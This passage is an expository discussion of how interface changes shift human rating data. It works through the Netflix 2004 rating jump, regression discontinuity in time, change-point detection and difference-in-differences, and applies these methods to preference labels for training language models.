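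For the second test they used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of the comparisons, and one annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. These differences show sensitivity to the wording of the material being rated, whereas an interface redesign would change the wording of the question. A small extra survey did reword the question for one item, from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?" Across all the survey's variations, which also included reworded prompts, about 13 per cent of participants moved at least one score by 15 points or more. Some of them would probably have done so even if nothing had been reworded.

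Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. But the 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulations that drew five annotators per prompt. The appendix counts 17 flipped prompts with only consistent annotators and 11 with only inconsistent ones, which does not clearly match the 18.6 per cent.

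The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from an equally large random set of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully rates mild self-harm prompts differently from severe ones would have a high variance within the theme and so look inconsistent.

These results measure how consistent annotators are, not the effect of an interface change with a known date. But they suggest that a redesign that drives away careless raters could change the verdicts in a dataset, even if the remaining raters rate exactly as before.

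### Hard cases

Some real changes are difficult to assign to one cause.

Suppose a redesigned screen shows the sources behind each answer. Raters notice errors they used to miss, and ratings fall. The answers, the raters and the meaning of each star are the same as before. By the definitions above, the latent judgements have changed, because people now think worse of the answers. But calling this preference drift would be misleading, since the raters wanted correct answers all along.

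How to interpret the change in ratings depends on what the label is supposed to measure. If it is the rater's impression of an answer as she saw it, both sets of labels are accurate, and her impression changed. If it is what she would think with the facts in front of her, the old screen measured it badly, and the new one is an improvement. A company could test whether the sources on the new screen help raters find mistakes by planting known errors in some answers. If ratings fall mainly for those answers, the sources are helping. If they fall just as much for flawless answers, something else about the screen is probably making raters stricter.

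**A redesign that attracts different users.** If a simpler button brings in casual users who rate generously, the average rises even though no individual has changed how they rate. The redesign caused the shift, but converting old labels to a new scale would be a mistake, because each person's four still means what it did before. Yehuda Koren, a recommender-systems researcher, tested this new-user explanation for the 2004 jump in Netflix ratings. One check is to look only at people who rated both before and after the redesign, though people who stay may react differently to the new screen than those who leave.

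A change in how ratings are displayed can alter the products being rated. For years, Apple's App Store showed only the average rating of an app's current version. Every update reset the average, and the app displayed "No Ratings" until five people had rated the new version. From 19 September 2017, developers could keep their old average when they updated. Leyden (2021), in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, followed apps weekly for a year before and a year after that date to see how developers responded.

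Under the old rule, developers of well-rated apps had the most to lose from an update, and they updated less often than others. The link between high ratings and less frequent updates weakened immediately after the change and stayed weaker. Leyden estimates that an app with an average rating updated 33 per cent more often, or about every six weeks instead of every two months. That estimate comes from a model in which the effect grows in proportion to the rating. In the raw data, the chance of an update in a given week rose only from 12.7 to 13.5 per cent. Excluding the summer of 2017, after Apple had announced the plan, gave a similar result, so the increase is not explained by developers delaying updates until the new rule took effect.

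App Store users still gave one to five stars after the change. But an app's 2018 ratings may be for different software from its 2016 ratings, so comparing the same app's ratings from before and after does not keep the material the same. The displayed average also changed meaning, because it could now cover several versions. Apps showed "No Ratings" in 6.7 per cent of weekly observations after the change, against 30.3 per cent before, so more people could see an average before entering their own rating. In the joke experiments of Adomavicius and colleagues, people's ratings moved towards the numbers they were shown, but Leyden's study is about updates and does not measure whether this happened on the App Store.

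By analogy, chatbot developers could have the same problem. If they redesign the feedback screen and then retrain the model on the new labels, later raters will judge different answers.

Labels can also change meaning while the interface stays the same. On oDesk, a marketplace for freelance work, average ratings rose by one star over seven years, according to earlier research that *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that seller ratings had become substantially more positive in five online marketplaces.

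Their explanation is that raters do not want to harm the person they rate. If most sellers have nearly perfect scores, four stars look like a complaint, so a mildly satisfied buyer gives five. That pushes the average higher and makes four stars look even worse. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the increase in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards, and some of the rest to raters being more satisfied. Lower standards are a measurement change, because the same satisfaction now earns a higher score. Greater satisfaction is a real change in judgement, whether tastes shifted or the work improved.

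The marketplace also introduced a new feedback system. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public. A change in the consequences of a rating can therefore shift labels gradually, and an analyst who looks only for a jump on the day of the change may miss most of the shift.

A new scale may slow rating inflation. In the freelancer trial described earlier, Garg and Johari saw no discernible inflation in answers to their new questions during the test, though ratings from clients who hired often might rise by a full point after 100 ratings. They expect the average to stay low as long as new clients keep arriving, so a steady change in the rater population could hide a change in how each person uses the scale.

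### Whether there is a stable preference underneath

The four definitions treat the latent judgement as something that exists before the screen asks for it. If people construct their preferences while answering, the interface version $v$ affects both factors in the formula for a rater's labels, as it does when a reference note changes her mind:

$$P(y\mid x,a,v)=\sum_z P(z\mid x,a,v)\,P(y\mid z,a,v).$$

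Researchers can observe only the total effect of an interface change. If a rater gives four stars on the old screen and five on the new one, the new screen may have improved her opinion of the answer, or it may have made five stars easier to give. Repeating the comparison with more raters measures the total effect more precisely but does not separate these two causes. For the neutral answer about Kanye West, one screen might make the rater think of balance and another might make her think of evasiveness. She would then be making a different judgement on each screen, so there would be no single answer to how the same judgement would appear on the other.

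One reply is that someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts weakly prefers A, and a model can reasonably learn that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that reflect competing but legitimate considerations. They object when the choices depend on something the model should not learn, such as the order of the options, or when the rater has no preference at all. The percentage also depends on which contexts are averaged, and a company that collects all its labels on one screen has sampled only one context.

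PRISM contains evidence both for and against the view that people make up their preferences from nothing each time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found stable differences between people in how much they reward features such as length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings, which is hard to explain on that view. But the general priorities that participants had stated in a survey, such as factuality or creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of everyone's choices pooled together. The gain was small partly because the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights well.

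A stronger reply is that many differences in quality are too clear for the format to matter, which Ghafouri and colleagues think is likely. Their PluriHarms data gives this some support. When one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful than a similar one, annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in only 7.9 per cent of comparisons. Those prompts differed in wording and content rather than in the rating screen, so the result is only indirect evidence about redesigns. Bansal and colleagues found disagreement between scores and direct choices, which is a reason for caution, though ties probably explain some of it.

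The dispute therefore matters most for close or contested comparisons. If the ranking of two political answers depends on whether raters see a question about balance or one about directness, converting the old labels to the new scale would replace raters' answers to one question with guesses about how they would have answered the other.

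## Regression discontinuity and the jump in Netflix ratings in 2004

In early 2004, the average rating that Netflix customers gave to films jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Researchers outside the company noticed this some years later, after Netflix published a large sample of its ratings for a contest. They have documented the jump well, but not its cause. Two methods help narrow down the cause. One is a model that separates how generously people rate in general from how well each film suits their taste. The other is *regression discontinuity in time*, which estimates the effect of a change from the gap between the trends just before and just after it.

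### The Netflix Prize data

In October 2006, Netflix, then an online film-rental company, launched the Netflix Prize, offering a million dollars to whoever could first predict customers' ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own recommender. Contestants received 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, as Feuerverger, He and Khatri explain in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Each rating was a whole number of stars from one to five, with the date the customer entered it. Netflix drew these ratings, which ran from October 1998 to December 2005, from a database of more than 1.9 billion.

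To protect customers' privacy, Netflix deleted some ratings and changed some dates and scores before publishing the data. If it moved ratings by a few days, an overnight jump would look slightly gradual in the data. Netflix picked the customers at random from those who had rated at least 20 films, according to *Competition for Popularity in Bipartite Networks* (2009), so people who rarely rate films are probably underrepresented.

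Feuerverger and colleagues plotted the average rating by quarter and found a significant rise from about the beginning of 2004. They mention new rating definitions, a new recommender and a change in the customer base as possible causes, but write that the actual cause is unknown. The rise made the contest harder because the ratings contestants had to predict were mostly recent. The average was 3.67 stars in a sample that Netflix provided to resemble those ratings, compared with 3.60 in the rest of the training data.

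### Koren's three explanations

Yehuda Koren was a member of the team that won the contest. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, suggested three explanations for the jump:

- Netflix became better at matching customers with films, through a better recommender or a screen that made people more aware of films they would like. The recommender's suggestions led to 60 per cent of rentals, so an improvement could change what people watched and then rated.
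- People began to give higher ratings in general, perhaps because Netflix changed the descriptions of the stars.
- Most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and these newcomers may have had less refined taste than the early adopters.

In the previous section's terms, the first is changed material, the second is a measurement change, and the third is a changed rater population.

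Koren tested the third explanation by looking only at earlier customers, such as those who had rated films before 2003. Their ratings also rose sharply in early 2004, so he rejected that explanation. He did not report the size of the rise in this group, so newcomers could still have contributed to the jump in the overall average.

To compare the other two explanations, he used his contest model, a version of matrix factorisation that lets users and films change over time and that predicted ratings better than models without this feature. Leaving out one term, which depends on the set of films a person has rated, its prediction for user $u$ and film $i$ on day $t$ is

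$$\hat y_{ui}(t) = \underbrace{\mu + b_u(t) + b_i(t)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{p_u(t)\cdot q_i}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The baseline covers everything that doesn't depend on how well the film suits the person. In Koren's example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and a critical user called Joe gives 0.3 less than the average user. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.9. The interaction part adjusts this for Joe's taste, and might add 0.4 if he loves romances.

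Better matching should raise the interaction part, while a more lenient scale should raise the baseline. Koren found that the interaction part rose steadily from early 2004, and that the baseline jumped once, at about the same time as the raw average. The baseline jump was clear, though smaller than the total rise in the interaction part. He concluded that Netflix had been getting steadily better at matching people to films, and that something else had also shifted the whole rating scale.

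This split does not fully separate the two explanations. Films that nearly everyone likes have a high $b_i$, so if Netflix suddenly began steering all its customers towards them, the average baseline would rise even if people rated exactly as before. Comparing ratings of the same films in the weeks before and after the jump would test this. Interface changes other than new star descriptions could also cause a jump in the baseline. For example, Netflix might have started displaying higher predicted ratings, which would pull people's own ratings up if they responded like the participants in Adomavicius and colleagues' joke experiments.

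The change in star descriptions is Koren's hypothesis, and he cites no record of the older wording. In 2009, five stars meant "loved it" and four meant "really liked it". He supposed that five stars might once have meant something more objective, such as "superb movie", which would have set a higher bar. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, looked for a public record of any change to the site at the time of the jump and for clues in press releases, but found neither. They also asked Netflix, which did not reply.

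A jump of this kind can create false patterns elsewhere in the data. Koren noticed that films received higher ratings the longer they had been in the dataset. This was partly because more of the ratings of older films came after the jump, when ratings were higher. The jump came about 1,500 days after the data began, so any rating made more than 1,500 days after a film's first rating must date from after the jump. In Koren's model, the baseline rose mainly between film ages of 1,000 and 1,500 days. When he kept only ratings of films at least 1,500 days old, about 44 per cent of the data, the baseline no longer rose with age, although the interaction part did. He took this as a sign that people choose older films more carefully, rather than that older films are better.

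### How regression discontinuity in time works

Economists use regression discontinuity when a rule has a sharp threshold. Suppose students who score 80 or more on an exam win a scholarship. Students who score 79 and 80 are otherwise much alike, so if those with 80 later earn noticeably more, the scholarship is probably the reason. The exam mark is the *running variable*, which determines who gets the scholarship. In regression discontinuity in time, the running variable is the date, and everyone who rates after the threshold uses the new interface.

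The analyst first picks an outcome, such as each day's average rating, and a *cutoff*, the date of the change. She then fits one line to the days before the cutoff and another to the days after it. Finally, she extends both lines to the cutoff and measures the vertical gap between them. One equation describes both lines:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1(t-c) + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3(t-c)D_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

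Here $Y_t$ is the outcome on day $t$, $c$ is the cutoff, and $D_t$ is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. Before the change, the line has slope $\beta_1$ and reaches $\beta_0$ at the cutoff. Afterwards, it starts at $\beta_0 + \beta_2$ and has slope $\beta_1 + \beta_3$. The gap is therefore $\beta_2$. (Malik and Pfeffer write the equation with the plain date instead of $t-c$, which fits the same lines but makes the gap $\beta_2 + \beta_3 c$. The textbook chapter *Temporal Discontinuity Designs* measures time from the cutoff, as here, so that one coefficient gives the answer.)

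Suppose the average rating is rising by 0.0002 stars a day and reaches 3.46 just before a redesign. Just after it, the average is 3.58 and rising by 0.0003 stars a day. Then $\beta_2 = 0.12$ and $\beta_3 = 0.0001$. A hundred days later, the average is 3.61, while the old trend would have reached 3.48, a difference of 0.13. The method supports the 0.12 much better than the 0.13, because the 0.13 assumes that the old trend would have continued unchanged for over three months.

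The *bandwidth* sets how much weight the fit gives to days further from the cutoff. A narrow bandwidth relies on days that closely resemble the cutoff, but there are few of them, so the estimate is noisy. A wide bandwidth uses more days, but a bend in the long-run trend may then look like a jump. When Malik and Pfeffer fit a line at a given date, they give a day at distance $d$ a weight of $\exp(-\tfrac12 (d/h)^2)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 25 days, a day 25 days away gets 61 per cent of the weight of the date itself, a day 50 days away gets 14 per cent, and a day 75 days away gets 1 per cent.

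The jump estimates the effect of the redesign only if ratings on the old interface would have moved smoothly through the cutoff date. They may rise or fall, as long as nothing besides the redesign makes them jump then. Malik and Pfeffer make the stronger assumption that the previous trend would have continued unchanged. The data cannot confirm either assumption directly, because nobody rated films on the old interface after the change.

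### Malik and Pfeffer's estimate

Malik and Pfeffer calculated the average Netflix rating for each day. They dropped the data before 5 January 2000 because the number of ratings per day did not reach the thousands until then. They estimated from a graph that the jump occurred on or around 12 March 2004 and used that date as the cutoff.

They first tried to fit the trend with polynomials, giving more weight to days with more ratings. But the curve had so many bends that even terms beyond the seventh power of time remained statistically significant, so they switched to local linear fits, which can follow the bends by using a short straight line around each date.

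Malik and Pfeffer used *quantile regression* to fit the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles of the daily averages separately on each side of the cutoff. Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome, while quantile regression estimates the level that a chosen share of outcomes fall below. For the 95 per cent quantile, the fit penalises a day above the line 19 times as heavily as a day equally far below it, which pushes the line up until only about 5 per cent of days are above it. The 50 per cent line gives a typical daily average, and its jump at the cutoff is their estimate of the effect. The outer two lines enclose about 90 per cent of daily averages, a range they call a 90 per cent *tolerance interval*.

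At the cutoff, the tolerance intervals from the two sides did not overlap, so even an unusually low daily average after the jump was above an unusually high one before it. Malik and Pfeffer treat this as grounds to reject, at the 10 per cent level, the hypothesis that there was no jump. However, the intervals describe how much daily averages vary, so they give no margin of error for the estimated gap.

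They then tried each of the other days as the cutoff. The intervals failed to overlap on only three of them: 10, 11 and 13 March 2004. This is the most convincing part of the analysis, because if the method had found jumps throughout the six years, we could conclude little from this one. The cluster of four days may be noise, a sign that Netflix introduced a change gradually, as companies often do with new features, or a side effect of the altered dates in the published data.

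The result depends on a sensible bandwidth. Malik and Pfeffer first used cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and selects the bandwidth that best predicts the hidden part. With the resulting bandwidth of 6 days, the test of other dates found many jumps, probably because a fit based on so few days follows short-lived ups and downs. Cross-validation is meant to predict the whole series well rather than to estimate one gap. Very large bandwidths also produced many false jumps. Malik and Pfeffer therefore report results only for a range of bandwidths in which the test performed well.

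The table shows those estimates and those from a second case in the same study. On 26 March 2008, Facebook introduced "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. Before that, people in the New Orleans network that Malik and Pfeffer examined formed about 314 friendships a day.

| Bandwidth (days) | Netflix: jump in average rating | Facebook: extra friendships per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.118 stars | 319 |
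| 50 | 0.126 stars | 278 |
| 75 | 0.124 stars | 228 |
| 100 | 0.119 stars | 201 |

The cause of the Netflix jump is unknown, but the estimate of its size hardly changes when the bandwidth quadruples. The researchers chose the range after seeing the test results, which gave them some freedom, but this probably did not matter much because the estimates are so close together. The size of the effect is less certain in the Facebook case, where the cause is known but estimates run from a 64 per cent increase to slightly more than a doubling.

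A jump of 0.12 stars is about 3 per cent of the distance between one star and five. The average would rise by the same amount if 12 in every 100 ratings moved up by one star. When old and new ratings are pooled, as in the kettle example, a jump of this size could easily reverse the order of two similar films.

### Why the estimate is smaller than the visible rise

The rise from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars is the difference between the general level of ratings before the jump and the level after it. It therefore includes any gradual increase during those periods, which regression discontinuity leaves out. For example, if ratings rise by 0.08 stars a year throughout and also jump by 0.12 stars on one day, the average for the year after the jump is 0.20 stars higher than the average for the year before.

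Malik and Pfeffer report that ratings averaged about 3.44 before the cutoff, so a jump of 0.12 takes them to about 3.56. Getting above 3.6 also requires a gradual rise, which Koren found in the interaction part of his model. The baseline part of his model roughly corresponds to $\beta_2$, where a sudden shift appears, and the interaction part to $\beta_3$, where a gradual improvement in matching starting in early 2004 mainly appears.

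Therefore, 0.12 stars is a better starting point than 0.2 for adjusting old labels to account for an interface change. Adding 0.2 stars to every old rating would also remove some of the real improvement in how well films suited their viewers. But even 0.12 is the right correction only if an interface change caused the whole jump.

MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by the research group GroupLens, gives a reason not to take this for granted. When it replaced its drop-down menu with clickable stars, it also removed a legend explaining what each star value meant, but broad trends in the ratings did not change, according to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). GroupLens describes the distribution of ratings as "surprisingly consistent" over 17 years. Neither observation is a formal estimate, and a shift of a tenth of a star would be easy to miss on a chart of monthly averages.

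### What can go wrong when the running variable is time

Economists often use this method to study environmental and energy policy. In *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, a guide for these economists, Hausman and Rapson (2018) warn that the method is weaker in several ways than comparing students on either side of an exam threshold.

One weakness is that the method often relies on data far from the cutoff. With more students, an analyst can use a narrower range of marks around 80. But a single series has only one average per day, so an analyst can add days only by going further back and forward in time. This is true even for a site with millions of users, because more ratings make each day's average more precise but do not add days. Trying several bandwidths, as Malik and Pfeffer did, shows whether distant data drive the result. An analyst can also let the trends curve, by adding squared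 time on each side, and check whether the gap remains.

Hausman and Rapson also suggest a two-step approach. The analyst first uses a long stretch of data to estimate the effects of factors such as the day of the week and the season. She then subtracts those effects and fits the two lines to what remains, within a narrow window around the cutoff. For film ratings, this would prevent an ordinary weekend effect from looking like a jump when the window covers only a few weeks.

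Each day's average rating also tends to resemble the previous day's, because the same new releases, holidays and recommendations affect both. Because of this *autocorrelation*, a series of daily averages contains less information than the same number of independent days. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, which falls geometrically as days get further apart, 60 days give about as precise an average as seven independent days would. Standard errors that ignore this are too small, and a random drift can look like a real change. The analyst can check whether the errors around the fitted lines are correlated from one day to the next, and use standard errors that allow for it.

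Malik and Pfeffer did not find a good way to account for autocorrelation. Standard time-series models required them to replace each day's average with its change from the previous day, which reduces a lasting jump to a single unusual value. A more flexible model gave similar results, but its intervals were about as wide as those of other methods, so they suspected that it also failed to capture the autocorrelation. Their test of other dates partly makes up for this, because if ordinary drift could produce a gap like the one in March 2004, it should have done so on some other date in six years.

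A website often changes several things at once. If Netflix had improved its recommender and reworded its stars on the same night, the estimate of 0.12 would include both effects. An analyst with access to the company's records can look for other releases on that date. Without those records, she can check for a jump in something the new interface should not affect, such as the average age of the films people rated. A jump there would suggest that the mix of films changed too. She can also check whether ratings jumped among people still on the old interface, such as any who used an older app.

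Some events recur on the same date each year, such as a holiday or the start of a sales season. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) offers a general approach to thresholds where the outcome would have jumped anyway: use other periods, in which the change of interest had not happened, to estimate the unwanted part. Its example concerns the effect of fiscal laws on the debt of Italian towns. By analogy, if average ratings jumped by 0.12 stars on 12 March 2004 and by 0.02 on the same date in 2003, the correction would leave 0.10. This works only if the recurring event has the same effect each year. (The 0.02 is invented. Malik and Pfeffer's test found no clear jump in March of any other year.)

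Anticipation is a problem when people know about a change in advance. In the scholarship example, an analyst would check whether suspiciously many students scored exactly 80, which might mean that some had manipulated their marks. Hausman and Rapson point out that such tests often do not work when the cutoff is a date, since every day occurs once, but people may still choose when to act. Users who dislike an announced redesign might rush to rate films before it arrives, and paid annotators who receive new guidelines on Friday may start following them before the new screen appears on Monday. A sudden rise or fall in the number of ratings near the cutoff would be a warning sign.

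The usual remedy is to leave out the days around the cutoff and fit the lines to the rest, which economists call a *donut* design. This also helps when a company introduces a change over several days, as Netflix may have done in March 2004. However, both lines then have to extend across the missing days, so the result depends more on the assumed trends. Leyden made a similar check in his App Store study by excluding the months between Apple's announcement and the new rule. Anticipation is unlikely to explain the Netflix jump, because Malik and Pfeffer found no public announcement.

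Users may adapt after the change, pressing a new button more at first because it is new and then returning to their old habits. The gap at the cutoff would then exaggerate the lasting effect. The Netflix estimates do not show this pattern, but the Facebook estimates are consistent with it. They are largest when the regression concentrates on the days closest to the launch, perhaps because people quickly added the old friends whom the feature suggested.

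An effect can also build up over time, as ratings inflation did in the marketplace that made private feedback public. Suppose a redesign immediately raises ratings by 0.06 stars. The recommender learns from the higher ratings and displays higher predictions, so each day ratings rise by half of the previous day's increase. The total effect approaches $0.06/(1-0.5) = 0.12$ stars, twice the initial jump. To check for adaptation, the analyst can leave out the first few weeks after the change and see whether the estimated gap grows or shrinks. She can also compare people's first ratings on the new screen with their later ones. But estimates that use data further from the cutoff rely more on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

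### Applying the method to pairwise feedback

The same design could detect changes in the comparisons that developers collect to train language models, though this is an analogy, since the Netflix data contain only star ratings. Outsiders rarely have the data to try it, but a company with dated records of its own comparisons could.

Pairwise data has no average rating, so the analyst needs another outcome that means the same thing every day. Two options are the *tie rate*, which is the share of comparisons in which the rater presses the tie button, and the share in which the rater chooses the longer answer. The share of raters who choose "answer A" is useless if the screen assigns the labels A and B at random, because it stays near 50 per cent whatever raters think.

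Suppose a company rewords its tie button from "equally good" to "about the same". It collects 2,000 comparisons a day, about 15 per cent of them ties. If an analyst fits straight lines to the 30 days on each side of the change, the standard error of the estimated jump in the tie rate is about 0.4 percentage points, assuming the days are independent. A jump of one point would therefore probably be visible, though autocorrelation would make it harder to detect.

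For the share choosing the longer answer, the analyst can put the same two lines inside a logistic model:

$$\log\frac{P_t}{1-P_t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(t-c) + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3(t-c)D_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the probability that a rater picks the longer answer on day $t$. If that probability falls from 60 to 55 per cent at the cutoff, $\beta_2$ is about −0.20. The units are those of score gaps in the Bradley–Terry model, so the change is roughly equivalent to taking 0.20 points from the longer answer's score in an average comparison.

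The two outcomes can affect each other. Dropping ties raises the better answer's share of the remaining votes, as in the earlier tie-button example. If longer answers are usually better, a more popular tie button could raise their share in the same way. An analyst who saw only that share might wrongly conclude that the new screen made raters care more about length. It is safer to report how often raters choose the longer answer, the shorter answer and the tie button, each as a percentage of all comparisons.

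A more serious problem arises if the company releases a new model on the same day as the new screen. $D_t$ then switches from 0 to 1 for both changes at once, and the gap is

$$\beta_2 = \beta_{\text{screen}} + \beta_{\text{model}}.$$

If the tie rate falls by four percentage points, the screen may have caused the whole fall. Or the screen may have raised the tie rate by two points while the new model lowered it by six, because its two answers to a prompt differ more in quality. Any pair of effects that adds up to minus four fits the data equally well. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

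If the company changes the screen three weeks before it releases the model, the analyst can estimate a jump at each date, though the short period between them makes the estimates noisier. If the company still collects some comparisons of the old model's answers after the release, she can look for a jump in those alone. Comparing only pairs with similar differences in length would not be enough, because the new model's answers may also differ in accuracy or tone, which can affect how often raters see a tie.

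## Changes that are gradual, undated or hidden by averages

Regression discontinuity in time needs a date on which users switched to the new interface. Sometimes nobody recorded the date, or the company moved users over in stages. An interface change can also alter many labels without changing their average, so a fit to daily averages shows no jump.

### Finding an unrecorded date

*Change-point detection* estimates when a data series changed. One of its oldest methods is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each observation and keeps a running total of the differences. The total falls while observations are below the average and rises while they are above it, so the total changes direction at the point of change.

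Here is the calculation for ten invented weeks of thumbs-up ratings, which average 62 per cent.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up (%) | 61 | 59 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 60 | 66 | 64 | 65 | 65 |
| Difference from 62 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | +4 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Running total | −1 | −4 | −6 | −6 | −10 | −12 | −8 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

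The total is furthest from zero after week 6, so the best guess is that something changed between weeks 6 and 7. The average was 60 per cent before that point and 65 per cent after it.

To see whether chance could explain this, the analyst can shuffle the ten numbers and recalculate the total. The total reaches 12 in either direction in only 1.6 per cent of all possible orders. This figure allows for the search over dates, because every shuffled order gets the same search.

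However, shuffling assumes that all orders would be equally likely without a change, which is false if ratings drift. Suppose the share had risen steadily by one point a week, from 57.5 to 66.5 per cent. The running total would reach −12.5 after week 5, which is further from zero than in the example with a jump. CUSUM alone can show that a series did not stay level, but not whether it jumped or climbed gradually.

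A company that wants to catch a change as it happens can use a running version. It chooses a normal level, say 60 per cent, and an allowance, say two points. Each week it subtracts 62 from the share and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative. In the example, the total stays at zero for six weeks and then rises to 4, 6, 9 and 12. An alarm set at 8 would go off in week 9, the third week at the new level. A lower setting would catch the change sooner but raise more false alarms.

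### Testing for a jump at an unknown date

Porter and Yu (2015), in *Regression discontinuity designs with unknown discontinuity points*, developed a test that can distinguish a jump from a smooth trend. Their examples come from economics. For instance, a university may keep its scholarship threshold secret, so outside researchers have to estimate it. For ratings, the unknown threshold would be the date of a redesign.

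The analyst fits one smooth curve through the whole series, assuming there is no jump. The curve can't follow a sudden rise, so it is too high just before the jump and too low just after it. Values on neighbouring days close to the jump therefore tend to fall on the same side of the curve. The test multiplies the deviations of nearby days from the curve and adds up the products, which tend to cancel out if there is no jump but are mostly positive near one.

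Porter and Yu create artificial series to find out how large a sum could arise by chance. They keep the fitted curve and multiply each day's miss by either −0.62 or 1.62, chosen at random with probabilities that make the average miss zero and keep its variance the same. If the real sum is larger than the sums from 95 per cent of the artificial series, the test rejects a smooth trend at the 5 per cent level.

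The analyst then estimates the date by running a regression discontinuity at each candidate date and picking the one with the largest jump. Porter and Yu suggest searching only the middle 70 per cent of the data. They prove that, under their assumptions and with enough data, her estimate of the jump is as precise as if she had known the date.

Those assumptions fit ratings poorly in two ways. They exclude outcomes that take only two values, such as a single thumbs up or down, although daily averages may be close enough to continuous. Autocorrelation is probably the bigger problem. Real ratings contain runs of similar days, but the artificial series break these up by multiplying each day's residual by an independent random factor. The test could therefore report a run as a jump.

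An analyst might instead skip this test and check the jump at every date for significance separately. This almost guarantees a finding. If nothing has changed and she tests 100 independent dates at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 99.4 per cent. The largest jump will typically be about 2.7 standard errors from zero. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, she would have to require about 3.5 standard errors instead of the usual two. (Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so 100 consecutive days count as fewer than 100 independent tests.)

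Porter and Yu cite simulations in which even a test with a threshold designed for the largest of many jumps gave false alarms much more often than its nominal rate. They also describe a method for finding several changes, which locates the largest jump, leaves out the data around it and searches again. Each round can produce a false alarm, so the method tends to find too many changes.

Malik and Pfeffer had a mild form of this problem because they picked the date of the Netflix jump from a graph. They mention Porter and Yu's work as a possible extension. Evidence from outside the ratings, such as archived screenshots or app release notes, is better still. If it shows when the screen changed, the analyst can test that one date and doesn't have to correct for having searched for it.

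### When users switch at different times

Suppose a redesign raises the thumbs-up share by five percentage points, and the company moves a tenth of its users to the new screen each week. The overall share then rises by half a point a week for ten weeks. Because there is no jump on any date, the rise looks like preference drift. But if the company recorded when each user switched, the analyst can line users up by weeks since their own switch and see the five-point jump.

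She can also compare users who have switched with those who haven't yet, using *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. In this invented example, one group gets the new screen in March and the other keeps the old one until April.

| Thumbs-up share | February | March | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New screen in March | 58% | 65% | +7 |
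| Old screen until April | 62% | 64% | +2 |
| Difference in changes | | | +5 |

The estimated effect is five points. Comparing the groups only in March would give one point, because the people who switched first were already stricter raters. Comparing the first group only with its own past would give seven points, because ratings were also rising on the old screen.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups' ratings would have changed by the same amount without the redesign. The analyst can't test this directly, but she can check whether the two groups' ratings moved together in the months before the redesign. The assumption is most plausible if the company chose the first group at random, and less plausible if the first users volunteered for a trial version or all live in one country.

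Parallel trends can fail even if opinions change equally in both groups. In the threshold model, suppose that 50 per cent of one group's ratings and 90 per cent of the other's are thumbs up, and that every judgement rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The first share rises by 7.9 points and the second by only 3.1, because most of the second group's judgements were already above the cutpoint. If the first group got a new screen that month, the analyst would wrongly attribute 4.8 points of the increase to the screen.

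Another error can arise when the effect grows over time. Suppose that the first group's ratings rise by three points at once and by two more over the next month. The second group switches during that month, and its ratings also rise by three points. An analyst who uses the first group for comparison subtracts its two points of growth and estimates an effect of one point instead of three. Comparing the second group with people who are still on the old screen avoids this error.

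The groups may also influence each other. If the company retrains its recommender on labels from the new screen, people on the old screen get different recommendations, and their ratings may change too. The comparison would then miss part of the redesign's total effect.

### A stable average on MovieLens

In 2003, MovieLens began letting users give half stars as well as whole ones. GroupLens found that the distribution of ratings was consistent across the years before and after this change, but its chart shows only each month's mean, median and standard deviation.

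The published MovieLens data have no column for the interface version. Each row holds a user, a film, a rating and a time, as Harper and Konstan (2015) explain in *The MovieLens datasets*. Researchers can still tell from the ratings roughly when the scale changed. According to GroupLens's notes, an early dataset has only whole stars and a later one has half stars, so the first half-star ratings must come from after the change. But if a company only rewords its star descriptions, the stored values look the same as before.

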